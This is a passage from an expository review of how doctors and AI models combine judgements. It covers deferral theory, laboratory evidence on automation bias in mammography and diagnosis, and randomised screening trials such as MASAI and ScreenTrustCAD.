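The combined error of 0.45 is lower than the machine's 0.50 because the doctor has more weight where she is better. Her advantage there also has to be large enough. If her errors were 1.00 and 0.50 and the machine's were 0.35 and 0.65, each would have the same average error as before, but the same weights would give a combined error of 0.53, which is worse than the machine alone. The two can still complement each other when both do worse on the same type of case, such as low-resolution images, if the gap between their errors varies enough from one type to the other.

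In the table, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity always leaves at least one type of case with no improvement over the person alone. If every type improved, the machine would have to be better on every type, and complementarity would be impossible. A hospital should therefore check whether the patients who gain nothing belong to a particular ethnic or age group.

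The result about fixed weights assumes that the combined error lies between the two individual errors, but averaging two numerical estimates can produce a smaller error than either. If the doctor grades a patient one step too high and the machine grades him one step too low, the average of their grades is exactly right.

### No free lunch

A formula might also use each member's confidence, but *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that this offers no guarantee either. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions where the aim is to be right as often as possible. Each member gives a well-calibrated probability, and a fixed rule turns these probabilities alone into an answer. If the rule is never less accurate than the least accurate member, whatever the cases are like, it must always follow the same member. The only exceptions are unimportant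 ties at 50% and cases where another member is completely certain.

Averaging can fail even when the reader and the model are both perfectly calibrated. In a hypothetical set of 90 scans, 20 are healthy and 70 show cancer. The reader recognises 60 of the cancers with certainty but can't tell the other 10 from the healthy scans, so she gives those 30 scans a 33% probability of cancer. The model recognises those 10 cancers with certainty but can't tell the other 60 from the healthy scans, so it gives those 80 scans a 75% probability. The average for the healthy scans is 54%, which is above 50%, so the rule wrongly answers "cancer" for all 20. The reader alone is right on 80 scans, while the model alone and the average are each right on 70.

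Now add 90 similar scans on which the reader and the model swap roles. Each alone is right on 150 of the 180 scans, but their average is right on only 140. The rule fails because a probability that is calibrated on its own may be badly wrong once the other member's answer is known. In this example, when one member gives 33% and the other gives 75%, the scan is always healthy. This would be obvious from a record of both members' answers alongside the diagnoses, but nobody could learn it from either member's record alone.

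Complementarity could still be common under this theorem. A rule such as averaging may do very well at a particular hospital, but calibration alone can't guarantee it. Independent errors can, as can data on how the members' answers relate to the truth. The theorem also doesn't rule out having a person override a machine only when she is certain it is wrong. Peng and colleagues don't know whether a similar theorem holds for questions with more than two answers. The theorem doesn't hold for every measure of error. If the aim is to minimise the squared error of a probability, averaging is never worse than the worst member.

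### Learning to defer

Deferral means giving some cases to the machine and others to a person. In learning to defer, developers use data on both to decide who gets which case. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, train a classifier m, which answers questions about cases, together with a rule r, which assigns each case. If X is what the machine sees, h the person's answer and Y the truth, the aim is to minimise

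P[m(X) ≠ Y and r(X) = machine] + P[h ≠ Y and r(X) = person].

The first term is the chance that the machine gets a case and answers wrongly, and the second is the chance that the person gets a case and answers wrongly. Each training example must include both the person's answer and the true answer. For chest X-rays, the true answer might be the consensus of three radiologists, and the person's answer might come from a fourth.

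A deferral rule improves on the machine under the same condition as overrides. Suppose it sends 200 of the hospital's 1,000 scans to the reader, including 40 where only she is right and 30 where only the model is right. The team scores 910, as in result A, but she reads 200 scans instead of 1,000. Developers can also cap the share of cases the rule sends, since her time is limited.

The simplest way to build such a system is to train the most accurate classifier possible, then train the rule. Training both together can do better because the classifier can concentrate on cases the person gets wrong. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) bounds the difference for yes-or-no questions. It measures the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible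 way. If the classifier's family has dimension c and the rule's has dimension d, the best choice of families still leaves a worst-case gap in error between 1/(c + 1) and d/c. With c = 1,000 and d = 10, this is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, so training in stages adds little error when the classifier is much more flexible than the rule.

Training in stages also makes better use of data, because the classifier can learn from scans that the reader never judged. A hospital may have 100,000 scans with diagnoses but only 2,000 with a particular reader's answers, and a new reader has different strengths. With joint training, the classifier may also be poor on the cases it leaves to the reader, so the hospital can't safely let it decide every case while she is on holiday.

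It can be extremely hard for a computer to find the best combination of a classifier and a rule for when to defer to a human. Mozannar and colleagues studied the case where both are linear, meaning that each compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Even if a perfect pair exists, no algorithm with a reasonable (polynomial) running time can always find a pair whose error is below 50% by any fixed margin, unless NP = RP. Most computer scientists believe that NP and RP differ, because if they were equal, a large class of problems that appear to have no fast randomised solutions would have them. Without deferral, finding a perfect linear classifier is easy if one exists.

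In the proof, the person always answers "no". The team then answers "yes" only when the rule keeps the case for the machine and the machine answers "yes", so both linear conditions must hold. Computer scientists already knew that learning two such conditions from examples is hard.

The result concerns the worst case, and practical methods often do much better. In a test on artificial data where the lowest achievable error was about 7.5%, an exact but slow method from Mozannar and colleagues had an error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for a faster approximation and 21.4% for the best earlier method. Differences were smaller on real data. For cloudy areas in chest X-rays, the team was right in 91.3% of cases with the faster method and in 89.4% to 90.8% with its competitors. For collapsed lungs, the faster method scored 97.6% and the best competitors 97.8%. The researchers recommend first trying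 a simple baseline that estimates whether the person or the model is more likely to be wrong on each case.

### Readers who change

These tests used answers that people had already given, so nobody responded to a deferred case. The person's answers are also fixed in the mathematics. But a reader who gets only the 200 hardest scans may concentrate more, or tire sooner, than one who reads all 1,000. If she expects the model to catch whatever she misses, she may look less carefully, and the number of scans on which only she is right could fall from 60 to 30.

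Time pressure can have a similar effect. The hospital's test produces 170 disagreements, and each takes time to resolve. A reader with a full waiting room may accept the model's answer without opening the patient's notes, and lose the information that made her overrides worthwhile. A limit on the share of deferred cases doesn't account for this time, because it treats a scan that takes ten seconds like one that takes ten minutes. It also doesn't cover a service with several readers. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that the result then also depends on who judges first and how later judgements build on earlier ones.

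Experience might improve the reader's overrides as she learns which scans confuse the model. She might also lose skill if she stops diagnosing on her own. Amin and colleagues find that if machines keep improving while people's use of them does not, the machine alone eventually becomes the better choice, however little the person's evidence overlaps with the machine's. To find out whether its reader is learning or losing skill, the hospital would have to repeat the 1,000-scan test and record her first judgements before she sees the model's answers.

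## Laboratory experiments on people who receive machine advice

In a laboratory experiment, researchers decide when the machine is wrong and can show comparable people the same cases with and without its advice. This lets them measure how people respond to advice, which the formulas for combining judgements assume. A meta-analysis averages the results of many such experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

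### Teams against their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the machine alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, so there were 370 comparisons.

Some experiments counted correct answers, while others measured errors or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison to Hedges' g,

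g = (team's average score − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On average, teams scored lower than the better of their two members, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They scored higher than people working alone, with a g of 0.64. If people alone averaged 70% correct, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the team would average 76.4% and the better member 78.7%.

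Results varied a great deal, depending mostly on whether people or the machine performed better alone. Teams outperformed both when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46). When the machine was better, teams did much worse than the machine alone (g = −0.54), even though the people in them gained more from advice than average. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed showed the same pattern.

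In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, people working with a model did better than the model alone on one task and worse on another. The interface, the pool of participants and the model's accuracy of 73% were the same for each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the model is wrong. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision, and such a team is more accurate than the machine alone only if more than half of the person's overrides are correct.

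The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the team did worse on average than its better member (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the team did better on average (g = 0.19), but this result came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The results possibly differed because creative work includes routine parts that a person can leave to the machine, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the machine each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show whether this helps.

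Most of those machines were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than their better member alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The interval for this loss overlaps the earlier one, so the result isn't evidence that teams have become worse. Division of labour was associated with better results, but this comparison is between studies that may also differ in other ways.

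Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the machine working alone. The other 91% can show whether people did better with AI, but not whether the machine would have done better alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and extraction for this preprint, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each step. If the agents misread a study design, the error would carry through to the averages. Reassuringly, the new results resemble those of the earlier review, which people carried out.

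### Whether participants had a chance to learn

Most participants in these experiments had no opportunity to learn the way people who read hospital scans do, by seeing thousands of cases and eventually finding out how some of them turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what participants could have learned. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback (telling participants the right answer after each case). Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

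In studies without feedback, people and machines together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.17). In studies with feedback, they tended to do slightly better (g = 0.12). The estimated difference was 0.34, with a plausible range from −0.01 to 0.69. Feedback seemed to matter most when the machine also explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, and with both it was 0.30. Perhaps people can't tell a good explanation from a bad one until they have seen which explanations accompany wrong answers.

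This is a reasonable objection to reading the 2024 average as a limit on what people can do, but it isn't yet good evidence that feedback works. None of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and the result for feedback with explanations rests on 24 comparisons. Researchers may have provided feedback mainly in tasks that people could learn. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues checked other features of the studies, such as the type of task, but they describe their results as correlational. In their May 2026 preprint, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, they wrote that explanations help "only" when people can learn from feedback, but they changed "only" to "mainly" in the published version.

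Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt, which is hard to arrange in screening because missed cancers can take years to appear.

### Advice with and without an explanation

If a person receives advice together with an explanation and does better than someone without help, the advice alone may account for the gain. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separated the two by pooling 33 studies in which people had to classify cases. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.)

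Explained advice improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, and by 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, explained advice would raise people's accuracy by about five points, and roughly one of those points would come from the explanation.

Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its conduct had distorted the result. Common concerns were unclear random assignment and the lack of a published analysis plan. Explanations had an effect of 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These ratings were lenient, because Haag still counted a study as low risk if its only fault was the missing plan.

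The type of explanation, whether scores for each feature, counterfactuals or similar past cases, made no significant difference. Haag suggests that an explanation may have to fit the task, which would not show up in a comparison of types across many tasks.

In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues did find larger gains over people alone in studies where generative AI gave explanations. But they compared different studies, while Haag compared groups within the same study that differed in whether they received an explanation, which better isolates the explanation's effect. Haag included only studies in which people saw the explanation while deciding, and left out those that showed it afterwards for use on the next task. His result also doesn't apply to developers who inspect a model before release, as in the case of the asthma patients.

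### Wrong suggestions and missing prompts

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers plant errors in the advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings while they rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. As Sánchez describes, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

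| Radiologist's experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was correct | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have rated the same 12 mammograms without a suggestion. The benefit of correct advice may explain part of the gap, and so may differences in difficulty between the mammograms.

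The rate of planted errors, 30%, is far above that of systems in clinical use. Based on the figures in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would be right on 62% of cases at that rate, but on 77% if only 5% of suggestions were wrong. This assumes that she would respond to wrong suggestions the same way at both rates, but she might trust a more reliable system more and check it less.

People may be no more likely to believe wrong advice from a machine than from a person. In an experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. The problem may be that people generally find it hard to judge advice when they are unsure.

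A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In *Automation bias in action*, ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme judged 60 cases without AI, then judged the same cases six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. The researchers had included 14 cancers that the tool missed. Readers detected a median of 71% of those cancers without the tool and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye tracking also showed that readers looked at these cancers more briefly when using the tool.

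This matters for the invented screening service. If the hospital's reader looked at all 20,000 scans with the model's flags beside them, she might find fewer of the 20 unflagged cancers than she would without the model. Her unaided accuracy would then overstate how many of the model's errors she would catch.

But everyone in the study read first without the tool and then with it, so no group read twice without it. Fatigue or boredom in the second round can't easily explain the result, since the readers' gaze changed only where the tool was wrong. The choice of cases is a more serious limit. Of the 60 cases, 40 contained cancer, and the tool was wrong on 28. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, puts the cancer rate in North American screening at about 0.4% and notes that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Both measured sensitivities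 could therefore be lower in practice.

Another eye-tracking study had a more encouraging result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women with and without an approved AI tool. Half of the women had cancer, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*. The radiologists were more accurate with the tool and looked longer at regions with real lesions. The researchers found no evidence of a change in average sensitivity or specificity. These results are compatible because the researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which, unlike sensitivity, doesn't depend on a single threshold. Average accuracy can also improve even if radiologists get worse at finding the cancers that the tool misses, as long as those are a small share of all cases.

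People trained in AI literacy can still be misled by wrong machine advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions when they wished. One group, chosen at random, received unaltered suggestions. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. This second group reasoned less accurately. The course may still have helped, but we can't tell because the trial had no group of untrained physicians. Here too, the advice contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a physician would expect from a tool that her hospital had approved.

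### Physicians who had GPT-4

Physicians had the opposite problem in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez recounts. Fifty physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine worked through up to six complex written cases. All of them could use their usual digital resources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Experts who didn't know who had used the model graded the answers for both reasoning and diagnosis.

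The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, but physicians with access to it scored little better than those without.

Nobody measured why this happened, but Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, fixed on their first idea or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez hypothesizes that a radiologist can check a marked region by looking at it, but that checking a diagnosis argued in fluent prose takes nearly as much work as making one. This would explain why physicians both neglect good advice and accept bad advice, since they can't easily tell the two apart.

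GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger. A stronger model should raise the scores of physicians who use it, if they accept more of its correct answers, but they also have to score higher to outperform the model alone. The 2026 meta-analysis is the broadest check on whether newer systems have changed the results. It found that people working with generative systems still perform worse, on average, than the better of the person or the system alone. But it includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably lags behind the models people now use.

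### Remedies and their measured effects

RSNA reported that after the mammography experiment, Thomas Dratsch proposed showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested none of these safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing the machine's confidence, and the 44 physicians made errors despite their training.

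Another common proposal is that people should decide before they see the advice. A reader who has already searched the whole scan can't search it less carefully because the machine flagged nothing. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses first and then investigate every disagreement, but presents this as a framework whose effects nobody has estimated. The seven clinical studies from Campagner and colleagues can't show whether deciding first helps, because every clinician in them did so. Deciding first may also have made them reluctant to switch to a correct answer.

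Other prompts to deliberate, such as a forced pause or a reminder that the machine can be wrong, have the same problem if they simply make people stick to their own judgement more often. In the hospital's test of 1,000 scans, only the reader was right on 60 and only the model was right on 110. If a prompt made her keep her own answer in an extra tenth of each group, she would gain 6 correct answers and lose 11. The prompt would help only if it made her more sceptical mainly where the model is wrong.

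Conformal prediction sets are meant to give one answer when the model is sure and several when it isn't. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested them on 450 people recruited online. Each person did one of three tasks: recognising an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. A third of the people had no help, another third always saw the model's three most likely answers, and the rest saw a conformal set. The researchers adjusted the sets so that both kinds contained the right answer about equally often.

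People given conformal sets were more accurate than people without help in all three tasks, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. They were also more accurate than people given three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The conformal sets were smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and people did best when the set contained a single answer. When the researchers enlarged the sets for the emotion task from an average of 2.5 answers to 2.8, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

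The model alone was right on 67.2% of the comments, so even with the better version, people scored eight percentage points below it. People also did worse than the model on names. People with conformal sets beat the model only in the object task, where they were already better than the model without help. Participants had 20 practice examples and got feedback after every answer, so feedback isn't enough to produce complementarity.

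The design of the sets may be partly to blame. Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's ranking of the answers and its probabilities, so a participant who saw "anger, annoyance" couldn't copy the model's best guess because she didn't know which it was. Hullman and colleagues note more generally that a set doesn't show how credible each of its answers is, so people have to invent their own way to choose. A calibrated probability for each answer would give them more information.

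| Remedy | Compared with | Improvement, in standard deviations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Advice without explanation | 0.09 (0.05 at low risk of bias) | Haag |
| Feedback | No feedback | 0.34 | Berger and colleagues |
| Feedback, where advice has explanations | Explanations without feedback | 0.60 | Berger and colleagues |
| Conformal sets | Sets of three answers | 0.4 to 0.7 | Cresswell and colleagues |

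The table can't be used as a ranking. The figures for feedback compare different studies, while the others compare groups within studies. Conformal sets were also tested against a weak alternative. Nobody in the experiment saw just the model's single best answer, which is what most systems show, so the benefit over ordinary advice is unknown. The size of a standard deviation also depends on how many cases each participant judges. With more cases, luck affects individual scores less, so the scores are less spread out and the same gain in percentage points becomes a larger effect.

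A hospital choosing between these remedies would learn most from an experiment that randomly assigns readers to receive ordinary advice, advice after they make a first decision, or advice with feedback, and compares their results with the model's alone. The experiment should count correct and wrong overrides separately, because a remedy can reduce wrong overrides while leading readers to follow more wrong advice, or the reverse.

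### Thirty cases in one sitting

A session of 30 cases is too short for most changes in behaviour. Berger and colleagues found case-by-case data for three studies, in which participants learned to follow the better machine when they had useful signals. An average over the whole session does not show this learning, and would not show growing carelessness either. No single session could show the loss of skill that researchers have reported among endoscopists after months of working with AI.

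Mistakes in these tasks also have minor consequences. A wrong answer in an online experiment doesn't leave a patient untreated, and participants paid mostly a fixed fee have reason to finish quickly. In the 2026 meta-analysis, paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which might be because they cared less or knew less about the task. Higher stakes wouldn't necessarily make people use advice better, since a doctor who fears blame might follow the machine to protect herself, or ignore it for the same reason.

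The experiments also differ from the hospital in what people know. In Cresswell and colleagues' tasks, the person and the model saw the same photograph or sentence. The hospital's reader also has the patient's notes, and some of her overrides are correct because she knows about the scar from surgery. An experiment that removes such information may underestimate what she adds, while one that gives her unlimited time to consult it would overestimate what she adds on a busy morning.

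Most experiments score people by how often they are right, which treats all errors alike. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who thinks a patient probably has psoriasis but might have melanoma. If she orders a melanoma test and he has psoriasis, the experiment may record an error. In a clinic, ordering the test would be the right decision, because a late diagnosis of melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary test.

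## Randomised and paired trials in working services

A randomised trial in a working service assigns people by chance to care with or without the machine. If the groups are large, later differences between them are probably due to the machine and the way staff use it. A paired trial applies both methods to the same people and compares what each would have found.

### How MASAI divided the reading

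Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, but breast radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a model could pick out the scans that need a second reader. It enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure.

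After a radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the woman to one of two groups. Neither she nor the radiographer knew which. In the control group, two radiologists read the scan without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored the scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Transpara's training data included cancers that radiologists had overlooked on earlier scans.

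One radiologist read each scan with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each scan with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, but first read the images without marks. For scores of 8 to 10, they then looked again with marks on the suspicious regions. The researchers switched the marks off for lower scores because the marks could distract readers or cause false alarms. Radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests, and could take a doubtful case to a meeting of two colleagues. For the 1% of scans with the highest risk, their instructions were to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false.

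So the model determined how much human attention a scan received, but unlike a system that learns to defer, it never decided a case alone. The table covers the AI group in the trial's first analysis, except for 306 scans that Transpara failed to score.

| Transpara score | Scans | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
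| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72 |
| Highest 1% (included in score 10) | 490 | Two | 136 | 278 |

The 7% of scans that had two readers contained 85% of the cancers found. This doesn't show how many cancers the readers missed among the low-scoring scans. The researchers had to wait two years to find out.

### Detection, workload and interval cancers

The first analysis, of 80,033 women, was a safety check. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The AI group's rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group, a difference narrowly within the range that chance could produce. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Lång and colleagues didn't time the readings, but estimate that at 50 scans an hour the difference is 4.6 months of work for one radiologist.

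The second analysis covered everyone in the trial. Sánchez reports that detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and that workload was again 44% lower. The third analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

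| Outcome (95% interval) | With AI | Double reading without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

The result for interval cancers was "non-inferior", which means that the trial ruled out a worsening beyond a limit fixed in advance. The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), set that limit at 20% more interval cancers with AI, taking the saved work into account. The upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio was 1.18, just under the limit of 1.20, so the trial passed. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the rates correspond to roughly 82 women with AI and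 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The limit is a value judgement. In a programme that screens a million women, a 20% increase would mean about 350 more interval cancers. A hospital with plenty of radiologists might reasonably refuse that risk, while one with a year's backlog might accept it.

Sensitivity improved by nearly 7 percentage points, but about two thirds of that improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening and only a third from the fall in interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. If detection had risen to 6.4 per 1,000 while interval cancers stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78%.

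Adding the two rates gives about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Because the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find. Apart from any difference due to chance, the extra 1.2 per 1,000 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found more than two years later or never. Finding a cancer earlier may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have come to light is overdiagnosis, which exposes her to treatment that can't benefit her.

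The trial can't yet separate useful early detection from overdiagnosis. In the first analysis, readers with AI found 184 invasive cancers, compared with 165 in the control group, and 60 cancers in situ, compared with 38. Cancers in situ have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argue that most of the additional cancers in the full trial were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This suggests a real benefit, but a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to cause harm. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds should help answer the question, because if AI merely found cancers earlier, there should be fewer left to find.

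According to Bertolaccini and colleagues, an Italian guideline panel already suggests using AI to assign mammograms to single or double reading, without waiting for those results.

### How much was due to the model

MASAI compared two complete ways of reading, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the marks, the scores or the instruction about the top 1%. The saving in work, though, came from the rule that 92% of scans would have one reader instead of two. Choosing those scans at random would have saved about as much work, but the model chose scans that seldom contained cancer.

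Single reading without AI would probably have lowered detection. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. Detection rose in MASAI, so the model's information seems to have more than made up for the loss of the second reader. This inference relies on separate studies, because no group in MASAI had single reading without AI or double reading with it.

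The readers also made a difference. They were supposed to recall the 490 women in the highest 1% by default, but they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have added to the whole group's total of 861 recalls. Some of the 301 may have had a cancer that appeared later, so we can't tell how many of these overrides were correct.

Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the readers. They expected a high score to make a radiologist more alert and a low score to make her less inclined to recall a patient. This is risky when the score is wrong. In the laboratory, readers were less likely to find a cancer that a tool had failed to mark than when they read without the tool. The interval cancer results in MASAI do not suggest that such errors outweighed the benefit. However, Lång and colleagues warn that readers could come to rely too much on the AI once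 they know that studies have found it safe.

The trial also took place at a single reading centre with one AI program and one type of mammography machine. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and no one with less than two years' experience was allowed to read alone. A service with less experienced radiologists could get a different result from the same software.

### Replacing a reader or adding one

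*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports ScreenTrustCAD, a paired trial in Stockholm that separates the effect of the model from the effect of the reading rule more cleanly. Two radiologists and Insight MMG, a program from the South Korean company Lunit, each judged the scans of 55,581 women without seeing the others' judgements. If any of them flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it with the program's output in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then count how many cancers each combination of first readers would have found.

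| First readers | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) |
| AI only | 246 | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1.08 (1.04–1.11) |

All the alternatives were non-inferior, using a margin of 15% fewer cancers detected. The researchers took that margin from an earlier finding that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter.

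The gain from replacing a radiologist was much smaller than MASAI's 29%, partly because of the threshold Dembrower and colleagues chose for the program. Using older scans from two Stockholm hospitals, they set it at the level where one radiologist and the program would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. They could have found more cancers with a lower threshold, but the radiologists would have had more scans to discuss.

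Because two radiologists read every scan in the paired trial, it can't show how a radiologist would behave if she knew that the program had replaced her colleague. The label "AI only" is misleading, because two radiologists still decided whom to recall. Only women who were flagged had further tests, so the researchers couldn't calculate sensitivity without waiting for interval cancers.

In the discussions, radiologists were less likely to recall a woman when only the program had flagged her scan than when only one radiologist had, even though a larger share of the program's flags led to a cancer diagnosis. When only one radiologist had flagged a scan, they recalled the woman in 14.2% of cases, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. When only the program had flagged it, they recalled 4.6%, and 22% of those had cancer.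 That makes about 5 cancers found per 1,000 flags from a lone radiologist and 10 per 1,000 from the program alone. The radiologists may have been right to reject most of the program's flags, but they may also have sent some women with cancer home.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of Transpara as an additional reader for 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists found 105 cancers, and adding the program raised this to 115. It also added work, as scans for discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. If the program had replaced one radiologist, the two together would have found about 110 cancers with 704 recalls, though this gain over two radiologists could be due to chance.

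The program and the radiologists missed different cancers. All nine invasive cancers that only the program found were of a type with a relatively good prognosis. The program missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A total count doesn't distinguish between these types, so a service could replace a reader with the program, find more cancers overall and still miss more of the most dangerous ones. This is only a possibility, because the German data include so few cases. In MASAI, dangerous interval cancers were, if anything, less common with AI. The AI group had 38 that were larger than 2 centimetres or otherwise advanced, and the control group had 48.

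More randomised and paired trials would help. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) found only three that they could pool. On average, detection with AI was 1.13 times that of standard reading, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.55. Five non-randomised studies, including one of 463,094 women in Germany's screening programme, gave an average of 1.22, with a narrower interval of 1.08 to 1.37. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that non-randomised studies would be expected to show larger gains if the women screened with AI, or the readers using it, differed from the rest. With only three trials, though, the difference between the two averages could easily be chance.

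### Detecting polyps during colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would turn into cancer. A detection program analyses the camera's video and highlights possible growths on the screen. The doctor looks at each highlighted spot and decides at once whether it is a growth.

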